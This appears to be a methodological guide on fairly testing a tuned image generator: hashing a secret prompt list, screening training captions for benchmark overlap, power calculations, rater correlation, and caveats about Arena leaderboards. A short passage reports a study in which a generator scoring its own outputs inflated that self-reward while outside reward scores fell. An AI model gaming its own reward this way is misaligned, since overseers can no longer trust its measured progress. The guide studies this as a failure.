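The final list has to stay secret until the test. If it stays secret afterwards, the company can reuse it for its next model, but outsiders can't check the prompts or the overlap counts. Publishing the list allows those checks but makes it less reliable for testing later models, whose developers may train on it. A reasonable compromise is to publish a cryptographic hash of the list before the test and the list itself afterwards. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so readers can confirm that the company didn't swap any prompts.

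### How one study screened its training captions

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) follows several of these steps using existing benchmarks. It studies generators that can also judge whether an image matches its prompt, and so can supply their own reward. This reward rose during tuning while scores from outside reward models fell. Using the outside models to score a small share of the training images prevented the decline.

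The tuning prompts were COCO captions, and the test prompts were the 553 in GenEval and the 1,065 in DPG-Bench, a suite of long, detailed prompts. Chen and Pan cleaned the captions, then measured the overlap between each caption *a* and benchmark prompt *b* as

$$C(a,b) = \frac{L(a,b)}{\min(|a|,|b|)}$$

*L* is the number of words in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. The denominator is the number of words in the shorter text. They removed a caption if *C* was at least 0.80 and both texts had at least five words.

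| Stage of screening | Captions |
|---|---|
| One caption per COCO image | 118,287 |
| After removing duplicates | 117,574 |
| Exact matches with either benchmark | 0 |
| Removed for similarity to a GenEval prompt | 186 |
| Removed for similarity to a DPG-Bench prompt | 5 |
| Left for tuning | 117,383 |

The rule catches small edits but not paraphrases. If someone changes "stormy sea" to "calm sea" in the stained-glass lighthouse prompt, *C* is 12/13, or 0.92. For the paraphrase that begins "stained-glass lighthouse in a storm", *C* is only 3/11, or 0.27. The rule can produce false matches too. GenEval uses templates such as "a photo of a bench", and the caption "a photo of a dog" would share four of those five words, giving exactly 0.80. False matches do no harm when over 117,000 captions remain.

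Each training run used 2,000 captions, so without screening it would have included about three of the 191 removed captions on average. The screening therefore probably changed the results very little, but it saves readers from estimating the overlap themselves. Apart from this screening, Chen and Pan did not use the benchmark prompts before the final test. They ran the benchmarks only on the checkpoint from step 2,000, although they had saved earlier ones.

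The screening covered the tuning captions, but the paper doesn't describe a similar check of the data behind the outside reward models (HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward). GenEval takes its object names from COCO's categories, so the tuning and test prompts share subjects even without shared wording. The featured version used outside scores for one sixteenth of the training images. On the study's main generator, this share did better on both benchmarks than the three others tried. If Chen and Pan chose it after seeing the benchmark results, the featured result may owe a little to luck, though they report results for all four shares.

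### Fixing the stopping rule

Evaluating checkpoints at a fixed training step takes the least work, but it can miss a method's best checkpoint. When Chen and Pan let generators rely entirely on their own reward, the results at step 2,000 were worse than those of the untuned models. Evaluating only at that step would leave out any better checkpoint before it.

Choosing a checkpoint on the development list avoids this problem but requires more images and judgements. Comparing five checkpoints on 500 prompts would take 2,500 human votes. The company could use an AI judge at this stage, because picking a poor checkpoint would lower the final human win rate, not inflate it.

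The company should write down its rule for choosing a checkpoint before training starts, including how many checkpoints it will compare. If a developer picks a step number by trying several on the test prompts, that number wasn't fixed in advance.

### How many prompts to collect

To show that customers prefer the tuned generator at all, the company needs about 190 prompts if the true win rate is 60%, or about 780 if it is 55%. With that many prompts, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the preference.

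Measuring inflation takes many more prompts, because the company has to compare win rates from a familiar source and a new one. The number of prompts needed from each source is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{d^2}$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two win rates and *d* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a 5-point difference between win rates near 60%, this gives

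$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.24 + 0.24)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

The company therefore needs about 1,500 independent prompts from each source, with one vote on each. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 380 prompts per source, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,200.

Existing human studies are much smaller. The study by Xu and colleagues could reliably detect a difference between its two prompt sources only if it was at least roughly 12 to 17 points. Pick-a-Pic's 500 test prompts are also too few. With one vote on each, the company couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 6 points, however many customer prompts it collected.

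A larger familiar list can reduce the number of new prompts needed. For a generator tuned on HPD v2, using the 3,174 unique prompts in the HPS v2 benchmark as the familiar list would cut that number from 1,500 to about 990. The company would also need a control model to separate inflation from differences in difficulty between the lists, and adding one could double the number of prompts.

At 30 seconds per vote, 3,000 votes would take 25 hours of rating time. Finding 1,500 customers willing to supply a prompt is likely to be harder.

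### Why extra raters don't replace extra prompts

The company might be tempted to collect fewer prompts and have several people vote on each. But people who see the same two images often agree for the same reason, such as a hand with six fingers. A second vote on that pair therefore adds less information than a vote on a new prompt. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* prompts with *r* raters each are worth

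$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nr}{1 + (r-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. When Wu and colleagues had people compare images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, two annotators agreed 65.2% of the time. For a win rate near 50%, that is a correlation of about 0.3. The table uses this value to compare four ways of spending 1,500 votes per source.

| Prompts × raters | Equivalent independent votes | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
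|---|---|---|
| 1,500 × 1 | 1,500 | 5.0 points |
| 500 × 3 | 938 | 6.3 points |
| 300 × 5 | 682 | 7.4 points |
| 100 × 15 | 288 | 11.4 points |

To match 1,500 prompts with one vote each, 500 prompts would need 21 raters each, or 10,500 votes. With 400 prompts, no number of raters would be enough, because the equivalent number of votes cannot exceed 400/0.3, or about 1,330.

The human study by Chen and Pan shows the same effect. Three people compared the featured version with a rival tuned model on 100 prompts. Leaving out ties, they judged the featured version the better match to the prompt 61.1% of the time (95% interval 51.7% to 70.3%). The study had 234 votes that weren't ties, but about 106 independent votes would give an interval that wide. Extra raters add more when people disagree. The raters agreed less about visual quality, and the 192 votes there that weren't ties were equivalent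 to about 185 independent votes.

If the company collects several votes per prompt, each rater should see a new pair of images, which also reduces the effect of random seeds on the result. A smaller study is still useful for catching obvious failures, as long as its authors describe it accurately. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, a study of language models, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) call their three-person comparison a sanity check and caution that it lacks statistical power.

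### Generating the images and collecting the votes

Once the model is final, the company generates one image from each generator for every prompt on the final list, with random seeds it didn't use in development. Both generators should use the same resolution and number of denoising steps. If the company adjusted other settings for the tuned generator on the development list, it should do the same for the untuned one. It should keep every image, including failures.

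The raters should be customers, because the claim is about customers' preferences. They should vote blind, with the two images in random left-right order. Chen and Pan also gave each rater 30 check items in which one image came from an unrelated prompt. They excluded the votes of one of the four raters, who scored below the 80% threshold set in advance. The other three got 87 of 90 right. Even with careful raters, a result from three people may depend on their tastes. Having 100 customers judge 15 pairs each would be safer.

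Chen and Pan asked separate questions about prompt match and visual quality, and found a clear advantage only in prompt match. The print shop's claim is about overall preference, so the main question should be too, but separate questions could help explain the answer.

The company should set the number of votes in advance and analyse them once. If it checked after every 20% of the votes and stopped as soon as the result was significant, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%. If it adjusts the model after seeing the result, the final list becomes another development list, and the next test needs new prompts.

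Afterwards, the company should publish the final prompts, the images and the vote on each pair. It should also report the number of exact matches and near-duplicates for each training list, the rule used to find them, and the number of prompts it removed. Customers may have typed names or other private details, so the company may need to withhold some prompts and say how many it withheld.

### Public voting arenas as a source of prompts

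Voting sites such as Arena receive new prompts every day. A developer can enter a model in the live voting or test it on prompts the site has published.

Most live prompts seem to be new. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 chatbot comparisons from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts had no close match (cosine similarity of 0.7 or more) on any earlier day. Many repeats were greetings, well-known trick questions, or prompts that one user had tried several times. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 7.3% of the chatbot prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Neither count includes image prompts, which may repeat more or less often.

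Even new prompts may favour a model trained on older ones from the same users. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a language model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. On 500 Arena prompts, their win rates against another model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the two versions with Arena data did slightly worse than the one without. Arena objected that the 500 prompts were a fixed list and that an AI model had judged the answers. So the experiment doesn't measure the effect on live human votes, but it is still a good reason not to treat Arena as an independent test of a generator tuned on Arena data, such as the one by Ban and colleagues.

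Singh and colleagues also criticised Arena for letting developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, they found that this selection could raise the best score considerably, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

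Some of the simulated gain came from finding a version that really was better, which is not a bias. Luck alone has a smaller effect. If 50 equally good versions received 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one would lead by about 14 points on average, or about 2 percentage points of win rate, which is close to Arena's estimate. A 14-point bias would be small beside the 69-point lead that Ban and colleagues report over the untuned generator, but slightly larger than the 12 points between their two tuned models.

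Singh and colleagues also submitted one model twice under different names and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052. Arena correctly pointed out that this difference is within the margins of error, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still benefit.

New votes after release remove this advantage. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. Under rules updated in April 2026, Arena also requires developers who announce a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

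Published arena prompts are a weaker choice for a final test because other developers can train on them. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the release of 140,000 chatbot conversations. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* let developers of unreleased models receive samples of up to 20% of the votes.

Live Arena votes would be a useful second test for the print shop. Arena sorts its image prompts into seven categories with separate leaderboards, so the company could look at the results for commercial design. It would still need prompts from its own customers to make a claim about them.

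### A checklist for a reviewer who has only the paper

- **Population:** Look for a statement of whose preferences the claim is about. Without one, the result applies only to people like those who wrote the test prompts.
- **Sources:** Trace the prompts used for the reward model, tuning, checkpoint selection and the final test, and check what any "held out" prompts were held out from.
- **Matches:** Look for an overlap count, and for a matching rule that covers edited prompts as well as exact copies.
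- **Checkpoint:** Find out how many checkpoints the developer compared, and whether it compared them on the test prompts.
- **Other settings:** Check whether the headline figures also appear in a table that compares settings, a sign that the developer chose them on the test prompts.
- **Judges:** Check whether people voted. If a reward model or AI judge supplied the scores, compare its training data and starting network with those of the training reward.
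- **Sample size:** Count prompts, not votes. For a win rate near 50% with one image pair per prompt, the margin of error is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of prompts. That is about 10 points for 100 prompts.
- **Separate results:** Look for a win rate on each prompt source, not just an average over all of them.
- **Arena scores:** Ask how many versions the developer tested privately, and how many votes the released model received after its release.
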